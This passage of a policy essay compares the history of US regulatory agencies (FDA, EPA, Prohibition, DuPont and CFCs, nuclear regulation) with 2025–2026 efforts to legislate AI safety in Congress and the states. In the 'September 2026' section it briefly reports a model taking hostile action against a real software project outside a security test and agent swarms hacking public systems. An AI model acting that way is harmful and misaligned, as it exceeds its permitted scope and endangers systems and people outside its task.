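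Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, was refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative already sold in more than 40 countries. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than science. The manufacturer complained to her superiors, who backed her. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected some 8,000 to 10,000 babies worldwide. American papers barely covered the story until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff gave it to the *Washington Post*. Kennedy signed the law that October.

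The law's most important clause required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, an idea that came from Kefauver's hearings, although the crisis itself was about safety. Thalidomide had exposed how loosely companies tested new drugs. More than 1,000 American doctors had given it to some 15,000 to 20,000 patients in a supposed trial, and the new law tightened FDA supervision of trials and required patients' consent. Companies now needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas under the 1938 law they could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days. The FDA also gained control of prescription drug advertising, 24 years after losing the fight for it. Congress dropped Kefauver's patent changes, his main remedy for high prices.

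Thalidomide is the most encouraging precedent for people who hope to regulate AI without a domestic disaster, because only about 17 affected babies were born in the United States. But thousands of children were injured abroad, and newspapers could print their photographs.

### From demand to enforcement

The table gives approximate dates for four agencies, with separate rows for the FDA's three rounds. "Enforcement" means the first major action against a company, or the first prominent win over one that resisted.

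| Agency or power | First organised demand | Statute | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug law | 1879, grocer's prize for a draft | 1906 | 1908, conviction of a headache-remedy maker | 29 years |
| FDA, stronger powers | 1933, officials' bill | 1938 | 1943, Supreme Court upholds a drug executive's conviction | 10 years |
| FDA, proof that drugs work | 1959, Kefauver's hearings | 1962 | 1970, Upjohn loses in court over the antibiotic Panalba | 11 years |
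| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 1941, Randolph's campaign | 1964, strengthened 1972 | 1973, charges against three large manufacturers | 32 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1967, scientists found a group to fight DDT | 1970 | 1972, ban on most uses of DDT | 5 years |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2007, Elizabeth Warren's proposal | 2010 | 2012, Capital One penalty | 5 years |

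The statute and enforcement dates are more certain than the starting dates. City groups campaigned against coal smoke in the nineteenth century, so a historian could easily add 70 years to the Environmental Protection Agency's total. Kefauver's hearings were a senator's project rather than the work of a movement. The table also leaves out every campaign that never won an agency, so it makes the process look quicker than it is.

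The two fastest agencies had a head start because the government assembled both largely from offices that already had staff and legal powers. It has much less to build on for AI. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that he thought the administration was already testing advanced models to some extent, but informally (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

If we count from the extinction statement of May 2023, the first major enforcement of AI rules would come in 2028 at the pace of the fastest precedent, in about 2033 at the pace of those in the middle of the table, and in 2055 at the pace of the slowest. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Its forecasters put the chance that AI would outdo top experts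 at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If these forecasts are right, even a campaign as fast as the fastest precedent would probably not bring enforcement until after such AI had arrived.

Those forecasts deserve some caution, because the same group expected a later date months before, and Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own research. A regulator could also be useful after such systems exist. But the forecasts would have to be at least five years too early for the timelines in the middle of the table to leave advocates enough time.

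### September 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, was running a security test when a model took hostile action against a real software project outside the test. The institute said no harm resulted. By September, Hawley and his fellow senator Richard Blumenthal were telling congressional leaders that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" had removed lingering doubts about the danger.

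Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links the surge of activity in Congress mainly to employees' warnings rather than to anything an AI system did. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Within about a week, members of both parties were founding a caucus, reviving older bills and pressing for votes. Solender adds that the parties now cooperate most often during crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022.

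The window for passing a law was very short. On 13 September Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and the next day President Trump called the danger a hoax. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the midterm elections. By 16 September, Everett and Gold judged the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut" (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, who had a bill of his own, told them that a broader AI law would probably be impossible even in the session after the elections.

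The obstacles here were the congressional calendar and the views of the people in charge. The public had not lost interest, as it does in Downs's cycle once it sees what a solution would require. In Navigator's polls, AI was still climbing the list of Americans' priorities in October. If public concern lasts, another chance to pass a law could come without a new disaster.

Kefauver had held hearings for almost three years when thalidomide became news, and Congress had one bill to take up. In September 2026 it had several, and Roll Call found that neither party had settled on a plan and no bill had enough support. The summer's incidents also had no widely recognised victims. As with the leak to the *Washington Post* in 1962, insiders supplied the story through employees' warnings, but the reporters in 1962 could describe harm that had already happened.

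### Prepare for a crisis, or act before one

The FDA's history strongly supports having a draft bill and a sponsor ready before a crisis. Preparation requires few resources, and in all three rounds the statute drew heavily on work that predated the scandal. Business people, officials and a senator's staff, rather than consumer groups, wrote the main drafts, so AI safety groups may do better by helping such people than by perfecting a model bill of their own.

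A bill drafted before a crisis may still miss the danger. People who knew the drug trade's abuses well wrote the 1933 draft, yet it would probably have let the poisonous elixir go on sale. Those who think an AI regulator is premature can fairly say that lawmakers who act before anyone has seen the harm have to guess at the remedy. Cavers himself doubted in 1938 that anyone yet knew enough to run a comprehensive licensing system for food and drugs. But laws written after a disaster tend to fit that disaster too closely. Congress required companies to test drugs for safety in 1938 and did not require them to show that the drugs worked until 1962.

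Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually know beforehand about the hazards behind disasters such as the Challenger explosion and Bhopal, but fail to act for organisational, political and economic reasons. The elixir is another example, since a search of the published literature would have shown that the solvent was lethal. On this view, governments needn't wait for a catastrophe to learn what to fix. But Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, and want attention on how companies run their current systems.

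People who fear loss of control have a further reason not to wait for a crisis. FDA inspectors could collect bottles from pharmacies and patients' homes, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it. If the first disaster could be irreversible, a plan that depends on one is very bad. Depending on a disaster also gives advocates a motive to exaggerate lesser incidents, and opponents will be quick to point out that motive.

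Modest steps taken before a crisis can make the response to it much better. Because of the weak 1906 act, the government had inspectors who could trace the elixir in 1937 and officials who had learned from years of failed prosecutions what a new law needed. Requiring frontier AI developers to report incidents, and staffing a small office to investigate them, might prepare the government for an AI crisis in the same way. These measures would be easier to win than a licensing agency and would produce evidence about whether one is necessary. But this approach can be slow. The FDA took 32 years to get from its first inspectors to the power to keep untested medicines off the market.

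## Legislators, parties and elections

Senators Copeland and Kefauver each kept pushing a drug bill until a scandal gave it a chance of passing. Advocates depend on legislators like them, because only a legislator can introduce, amend or vote for a bill.

### How movements gain a hold over legislators

The most direct method is to help decide who wins elections. After the first Earth Day in 1970, a group of its organisers picked twelve members of Congress with poor environmental records, called them the "Dirty Dozen" and campaigned against them. Seven lost that year, including the chairman of the House Public Works Committee. Some would probably have lost anyway, but the members who remained in Congress couldn't be sure of that. Endorsements also rely on legislators' fear of losing, and they only work if the group's supporters turn out and follow them.

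Groups can also do work that a legislator's small staff has no time for. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly give research, draft clauses and tactical advice to members who already agree with them. If that is right, expertise makes allies more effective but wins few new votes. AI safety groups have relied heavily on expertise. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety officially sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI developers. In California, sponsoring a bill means helping to write and promote it.

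The most useful legislators are those who share the movement's aims and keep working on them between crises. They are usually enough to get a bill introduced, but passing it also takes the votes of members who would rather not decide, and who pay more attention to elections than these allies do.

### What pension campaigners changed

The Townsend Plan movement offers one of the better tests of electoral pressure. The Social Security Act of 1935 let each state run its own Old Age Assistance programme, which paid pensions to poor old people, and decide how generous to be. The federal government matched part of what each state spent. The movement therefore faced 48 political settings with the same programme at stake.

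*Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky, 2005) compared the states over time, measuring how well the pension movement had organised in each one and how assertively it acted, for example by endorsing candidates. States with a stronger movement tended to spend more on their programmes, even after the study allowed for other differences between them. The movement's achievements also depended on the state's politics, as the theory of political mediation predicts.

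They then studied a 1939 Senate vote on a proposal for much more generous pensions. With so few cases, they used fuzzy-set analysis. They scored each state from 0 to 1 on how well it fitted a description such as "strongly organised", and then looked for combinations that regularly accompanied the outcome. Senators tended to support the proposal if their states combined strong organisation, assertive campaigning and favourable politics. The proposal failed because too few states had all three.

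This is better evidence than most research on movements provides, because it links organising to money spent and votes cast. But the Townsend clubs were strongest in the West, where party machines were weak and voters may have wanted generous pensions anyway. AI safety groups have no equivalent of the clubs. Their allied political funds can threaten to run ads against a member of Congress, but they can't fill a hall with voters in the member's district.

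### The Anti-Saloon League

Temperance campaigners founded the Anti-Saloon League in Ohio in 1893. The Prohibition Party had by then run presidential candidates for two decades without ever winning much more than 2 per cent of the vote. The League instead told its supporters, mostly Protestant churchgoers, to back whichever major-party candidate would vote against the liquor trade, regardless of his other beliefs or whether he drank.

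A small bloc that votes this way can decide a close election. In a district that splits 52 to 48, the leading candidate loses if slightly more than 2 per cent of voters switch sides. In 1905 the League turned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened its bill to let neighbourhoods vote to ban alcohol sales. He lost while other Republicans on the state ticket won, and politicians elsewhere noticed.

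The League worked through the states first, and by 1916 about half of them had banned saloons. In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a constitutional amendment banning alcohol, far short of the two-thirds it needed. Three years later, after the 1916 elections, the House passed it by 282 to 128. Democrats divided 141 to 64 and Republicans 137 to 62, so party barely predicted how a member voted. The new income tax helped the League by reducing the government's dependence on liquor duties, and the war with Germany helped by discrediting the brewers, many of whom had German names. The states ratified the amendment by January 1919, before the 1920 census could shift seats towards the cities, where opposition was strongest.

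Enforcement was weak from the start. The job went to a Treasury unit with about 1,500 agents nationwide. Wayne Wheeler, the League's chief strategist, wanted the agents exempt from civil service examinations, and the exemption let friendly politicians hand out the jobs. The government eventually dismissed well over a thousand agents for misconduct. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and Maryland never passed one. Members of Congress who had voted for Prohibition out of fear had little reason to fund its enforcement. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimate from deaths, arrests and hospital records that drinking first fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level and then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent.

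In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the Prohibition amendment, said it was as likely to be repealed as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. It was repealed three years later. The Depression had made liquor taxes attractive again, and a large women's organisation campaigned for repeal. Congress sent the question to specially elected state conventions, which bypassed the legislatures where the Anti-Saloon League was strongest.

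The League had won a very wide majority in Congress with a much narrower one among voters, because its method relied on politicians' fear of losing a few per cent of the vote. Once rival groups could threaten the same politicians, the majority in Congress disappeared. The law was also harsher than many supporters had expected, since it banned beer and light wine as well as spirits.

The comparison with Prohibition applies only partly to AI. Prohibition meant getting millions of people to give up drinking, whereas rules for frontier developers would bind a handful of companies, so a small staff might be able to enforce them. But an AI regulator would still need yearly funding from legislators who may have voted for it reluctantly.

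### How environmental policy became partisan

In 1970 the Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act by 73 to 0, and the House passed its version by 374 to 1. A Republican president, Richard Nixon, created the Environmental Protection Agency and signed the act.

Researchers usually measure how the parties have since diverged on the environment with the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard, which has recorded since 1970 how often each member of Congress takes the environmental side on votes the organisation selects. *Environmental Policy and Party Divergence in Congress* (Shipan and Lowry, 2001) used these scores to show that the parties had been moving apart since the early 1970s, when the average gap was roughly 20 points out of 100. By the mid-2010s Democrats averaged around 90 and Republicans around 5. The organisation tends to choose contested votes, which exaggerates the gap,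 but this could not account for such a large change.

Environmentalists were only partly responsible for this. Conservative Southern Democrats gave way to Republicans, and the Republican Party grew stronger in states that produce oil and coal. But environmental groups also endorsed more Democrats as the gap widened, which gave Republicans less to lose by opposing them. Skocpol dates the hardening of Republican opposition on climate change to around 2007, when conservative media and activists took up the subject.

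Partisan division has made major environmental laws harder to pass and to keep. In 1990 the Senate approved a major strengthening of the Clean Air Act by 89 to 10, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. Congress has passed little on that scale since, although a 2016 law on toxic chemicals had support from both parties. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history with no Republican votes, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. Three years later a Republican Congress ended many of the law's tax credits.

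Democrats would reply that a loyal party got them that law, and that decades of seeking Republican partners had not. Partisan support can produce more ambitious laws when the friendly party controls Congress and the White House, but it produces very little the rest of the time. The other party may also have the power and the motive to undo those laws.

### AI laws in the states

Congress has not passed a law on frontier developers, but California and New York have.

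| Bill | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September | Never became law |
| SB 53, California | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

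State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. OpenAI, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it covered models based on their size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He asked a panel of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only guarded support, endorsed SB 53.

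New York's legislature also passed a stricter bill, and Governor Hochul asked for changes that brought it close to California's. The movement got its law on the second attempt in California and in a second version in New York, in both cases after the parts that companies most disliked had been removed. Both governors are Democrats, so the opposing party was not the obstacle.

Legislators who sponsor these laws also take a personal risk. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary in June. AI political funds spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores said the money raised the profile of the issue, but other legislators may give more weight to his loss.

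### From state law to federal law, and preemption

State laws can push an industry into asking for a federal one. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) traces how this happened with cars. California began regulating exhaust fumes in the 1960s and other states were preparing to follow. Carmakers had resisted federal rules, but they preferred a single national standard to a different one in every state. Congress authorised national standards in 1965, and two years later barred every state except California from setting its own.

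Under preemption, a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Preemption is the most valuable thing Congress can offer the AI companies, so advocates can hope to get a federal regulator in exchange. It would be a serious loss for them if Congress granted preemption and got nothing in return, as the failed moratorium of 2025 would largely have done.

Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order's force depends on the courts and on how much states fear losing the money. The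 order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. If Congress followed that advice, child-safety groups would have less reason to help AI safety groups oppose preemption.

By June 2026 the debate was less about whether to override state laws than about the terms for doing so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by two House members, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. A time limit is a sensible compromise in principle, since it gives states their power back if the federal system disappoints. But three years is a long time at the current pace of AI, and Congress could extend the suspension when it expired.

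There are good arguments for preemption apart from the companies' convenience. A model released in one state reaches users in every state, and fifty sets of rules would burden small developers more than large ones. The argument against preemption is that states can act while Congress is deadlocked, as it has been for several years.

### September 2026 in the Senate

Three senators led the most promising federal talks that September: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) drew on Reuters reporting to describe their draft, which would have required developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government stop the release of some models, and overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government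 would have or who would run the safety tests.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar were saying no committee would act before the election. Cruz said the two sides did not yet have an agreement and that the delay frustrated him.

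That same day the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. It would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set binding standards. Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives his reasons:

- The bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".
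- Any federal standard also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties.

His first objection resembles that of the Republicans of 1963, who feared how their opponents would use a strong employment commission. His second is a demand for preemption, which Warner's pared-down bill evidently didn't meet. His complaint about haste has some merit, because unanimous consent lets a bill pass without a committee vote or amendments, and this one didn't yet have a number. Warner's supporters could answer that Cruz ran the committee where proper debate would have happened, and that he had cancelled a session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

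Republican senators were divided over AI regulation when Cruz objected. Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an article on the same day calling for compulsory testing of models before release. The next day Cruz also blocked a bill on AI deepfakes by Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The obstacle in September was a few Republicans in powerful positions, backed by a president who opposed regulation. Trump spent the day with technology executives at the White House, where they signed a statement of voluntary commitments.

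Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner promised to try again. Any bill Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start over.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

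AI featured in the midterm campaign mostly through data centres, the warehouses of computers that run it. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centres. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham after running advertisements that called Graham "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Graham had received $4.5 million in AI money, and that AI and cryptocurrency funds mostly backed losing candidates in competitive races.

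Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. They also note that voters chose restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. The poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about losing control of AI would have given the same answer. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

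Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. This is weak evidence that supporting AI hurt them without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which could be just as high. Defeated members also tend to come from close districts, where a national swing against the president's party is most likely to change the result.

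Voters punished some politicians for supporting data centres, which may make others more careful about AI companies in general. But this doesn't show that a legislator who votes against a frontier AI regulator will lose the next election. The Anti-Saloon League could name the governor it had removed and the bill he had weakened, but no AI safety group can yet point to a similar case.

### The contest for the Senate leadership

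Nine days after the election, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership and made AI regulation a main theme. He told reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the technology (Popli 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for harm, and changes to Senate procedure so that corporate opposition could not hold up bills indefinitely.

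On 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a plan on the new majority's first day. He suggested a Select Committee on AI and said Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human direction (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for compulsory independent evaluation and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026). He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that advised Congress until a Republican majority closed it in 1995. Schumer's spokesman promised comprehensive AI legislation and said Schumer had been working on an agenda with incoming committee chairs for months.

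Schumer, always the favourite, won by secret ballot on 1 December. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes the contest as mainly about whether the party needed a new face. The result is therefore poor evidence of how much Democratic senators care about AI. Schumer's record gives critics some reason to doubt his promise. He held nine private forums on AI in 2023, and Hickok and Rotenberg complain that the forums produced a report about funding with little on safeguards. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning talks on the bills that followed.

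A committee devoted to AI would give the subject staff and regular hearings, which movements find easiest to win, but similar committees on climate change did not last. House Democrats created a select committee on global warming in 2007 that could hold hearings but not approve bills, and Republicans abolished it when they took the House in 2011. Democrats set up another in 2019, and Republicans let it lapse in 2023. Senator Ben Ray Luján called in September for a bipartisan committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Republicans would have more reason to keep a committee they had helped to found.

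### Is AI safety becoming a partisan cause?

The evidence is mixed, but the parties are further apart than they were a year ago. Newsweek found that the average positions of Democrats and Republicans in Congress were close on safety and regulation but far apart on data centres, at 1.97 for Democrats and 3.64 for Republicans. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Democrats generally favour stricter rules but that both parties disagree internally. Hawley and Blackburn remain important exceptions among Republicans.

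Party strategy is now making AI safety a more partisan issue, however. In his letter, Hickenlooper lists AI safety, affordability and accountability as the three priorities on which Democrats will make their case for the 2028 election, and he talks of making them the party that Americans trust on AI. Trump has called the danger a hoax. Most Republican voters still favour more regulation, but they could follow their leaders, as many did on climate change.

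If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, the number of Senate votes limits what it can win soon. Hickenlooper put the Democrats' possible strength at 56 senators. Even with that many, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and eleven to override a veto by Trump, who stays in office until January 2029. Democrats could pass a much stronger bill if they won the presidency and both chambers in 2028. But if the shorter forecasts are right, the systems they wanted to regulate would already exist by then, and a later Republican government could gut whatever they had built.

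Bipartisan bargaining also requires concessions. To win Republican votes in 1964, the bill's supporters gave up the employment commission's power to issue orders, and Cruz's conditions today include giving up state laws. Some partisan laws have also lasted. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed without a Republican vote and survived repeated attempts at repeal, largely because millions of people would have lost their health insurance. The benefits of a regulator that prevents accidents are less visible, so support from both parties matters more to AI safety than it did to health reform.

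The League's example suggests that advocates should support Republicans such as Hawley as readily as Democrats, and be willing to oppose Democrats who side with the companies, as some did over SB 1047. That will be awkward for groups whose staff, donors and allies lean towards one party. It would also mean helping to re-elect people they disagree with on nearly everything else, as the League's supporters did for more than twenty years.

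## Industry as ally, opponent and funder

AI companies lobby the same legislators as safety advocates. In 2026, some AI executives funded election campaigns against regulation, while others asked Congress to let the government block their own models. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, did something close to both. Companies in older industries have also asked for regulation, usually for reasons related to who would pay for a rule and who would gain from it.

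### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread thinly over many. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise, but millions of people who each stand to gain a little usually won't.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
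| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an industry fights a public that is hard to organise, as carmakers did over safety |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: an industry quietly gets what it wants, as airlines did with limits on new competitors | Majoritarian politics: nobody has a special reason to organise, as with Social Security |

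A law requiring frontier developers to test their models would mostly be entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies would pay for it and everyone else would be slightly safer. Wilson thought such laws needed a skilled advocate who could rouse the public, as Senator Kefauver's staff did with thalidomide. But an expensive licence could also protect the companies that already have one from new competitors, while their customers paid higher prices. That would be client politics. The same bill might have both effects, and much of the dispute over AI regulation is about which would be larger.

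### Why a company might ask for regulation

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, argues that industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation, so when the people who build a technology ask to be regulated, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over". But reputable food companies wanted a federal law before 1906, and carmakers preferred one federal exhaust standard to many state ones.

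Rules can also restore trust. In the 1880s several European countries banned American pork, and large meatpackers wanted government inspection partly to win those customers back. A company may also be willing to take a precaution only if its competitors must too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives this reason for wanting legislation. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

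A less admirable reason for companies to support regulation is to burden rivals. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco, while its main competitors opposed it and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They argued that limits on advertising would make it harder to take customers from the market leader. Leading health groups supported the law as well. It probably did help Philip Morris, but it also gave the FDA the power to refuse new tobacco products.

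### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the theory. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

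The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont worked on substitutes but cut back around 1981, after President Reagan's election made further rules unlikely. It also helped found an industry alliance that opposed such rules. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force it to act. The following year British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica.

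In September 1986 DuPont changed its position and joined the alliance in supporting international limits on CFCs. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman refused three senators' request to honour the 1975 promise. On 15 March an expert panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

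James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, who studied the company's strategy in 1997, argued that DuPont expected to profit. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them until the law removed the cheaper product. DuPont also feared that the United States would act alone and leave European producers free to undercut it. These motives explain the change of 1986 well but the change of 1988 less well, since the company reversed itself within three weeks and the main new fact was scientific.

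A lawsuit had already made American rules likely before DuPont changed its position, and strict state laws might put similar pressure on AI companies. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, so a rule that stops them building better models would threaten far more of their business.

### What counts as capture

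Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. The political scientist Marver Bernstein described it as ageing in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In his account, reformers win a commission after a campaign that may last twenty years. Its first officials are keen but inexperienced, and they face well-organised companies just as their own supporters lose interest. Later officials follow precedent and avoid conflict, and eventually they mostly protect the companies they know, until a scandal or a lack of money forces a change.

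The economist George Stigler thought agencies often served industry from the start. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Companies want governments to keep out competitors and hold up prices, and they can offer politicians votes and money in return. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, fits his theory well, because it let no new company become a major airline between 1938 and the late 1970s. The theory doesn't explain agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency as well, since they impose costs on many industries at once.

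People also use the word "capture" for almost any decision they dislike. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), argued that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and worked for the change. A regulator that agrees with a company may have been persuaded by good evidence.

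### The agency that promoted what it regulated

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, which also made the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage the new industry and to keep the public safe from it.

The conflict soon showed in 1956, when the commission let a group of utilities start building the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own advisers doubted that there was enough evidence of safety. The commission withheld their report from the public. Unions sued and lost in the Supreme Court. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without harming anyone nearby. At the commission's long hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged its standards, and researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they also had doubts.

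Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its development work to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics of nuclear power had wanted the split, and so had President Nixon, who hoped that a separate body would license plants faster during the oil crisis. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the old commission is not a clear example of capture, because Congress had ordered it to promote nuclear power from the start and the industry didn't have to divert it from its purpose.

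The split did not end the complaints. In 2001 NRC staff wanted to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio early for an inspection, but the agency agreed to let it run for several more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint. The first reactor to go from initial application to commercial power under the NRC did so in 2023, almost half a century after the agency opened. NuScale, a company designing small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on one application. Critics argue that officials take the blame for an accident but rarely for a plant that nobody builds, even when a coal plant pollutes the air in its place. In 2024 large majorities of both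 parties in Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently.

The agency was only partly responsible for the decline. Utilities had already begun cancelling orders in 1974, as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. Still, people who think it is too early for an AI regulator can fairly cite this as an example of safety rules that may have caused deaths.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology. Hatz replies that a failed precedent can be useful even when the technologies differ. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, seems a good example. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American office that tests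 advanced models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Senator Warner's proposed AI Safety Board would have been part of that department too.

### Companies that employ the people who warn about them

Unlike tobacco companies, frontier AI developers have hired many people who think their product could cause a catastrophe. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's description of its "peculiar position" of developing a technology that it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. The company calls this a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders.

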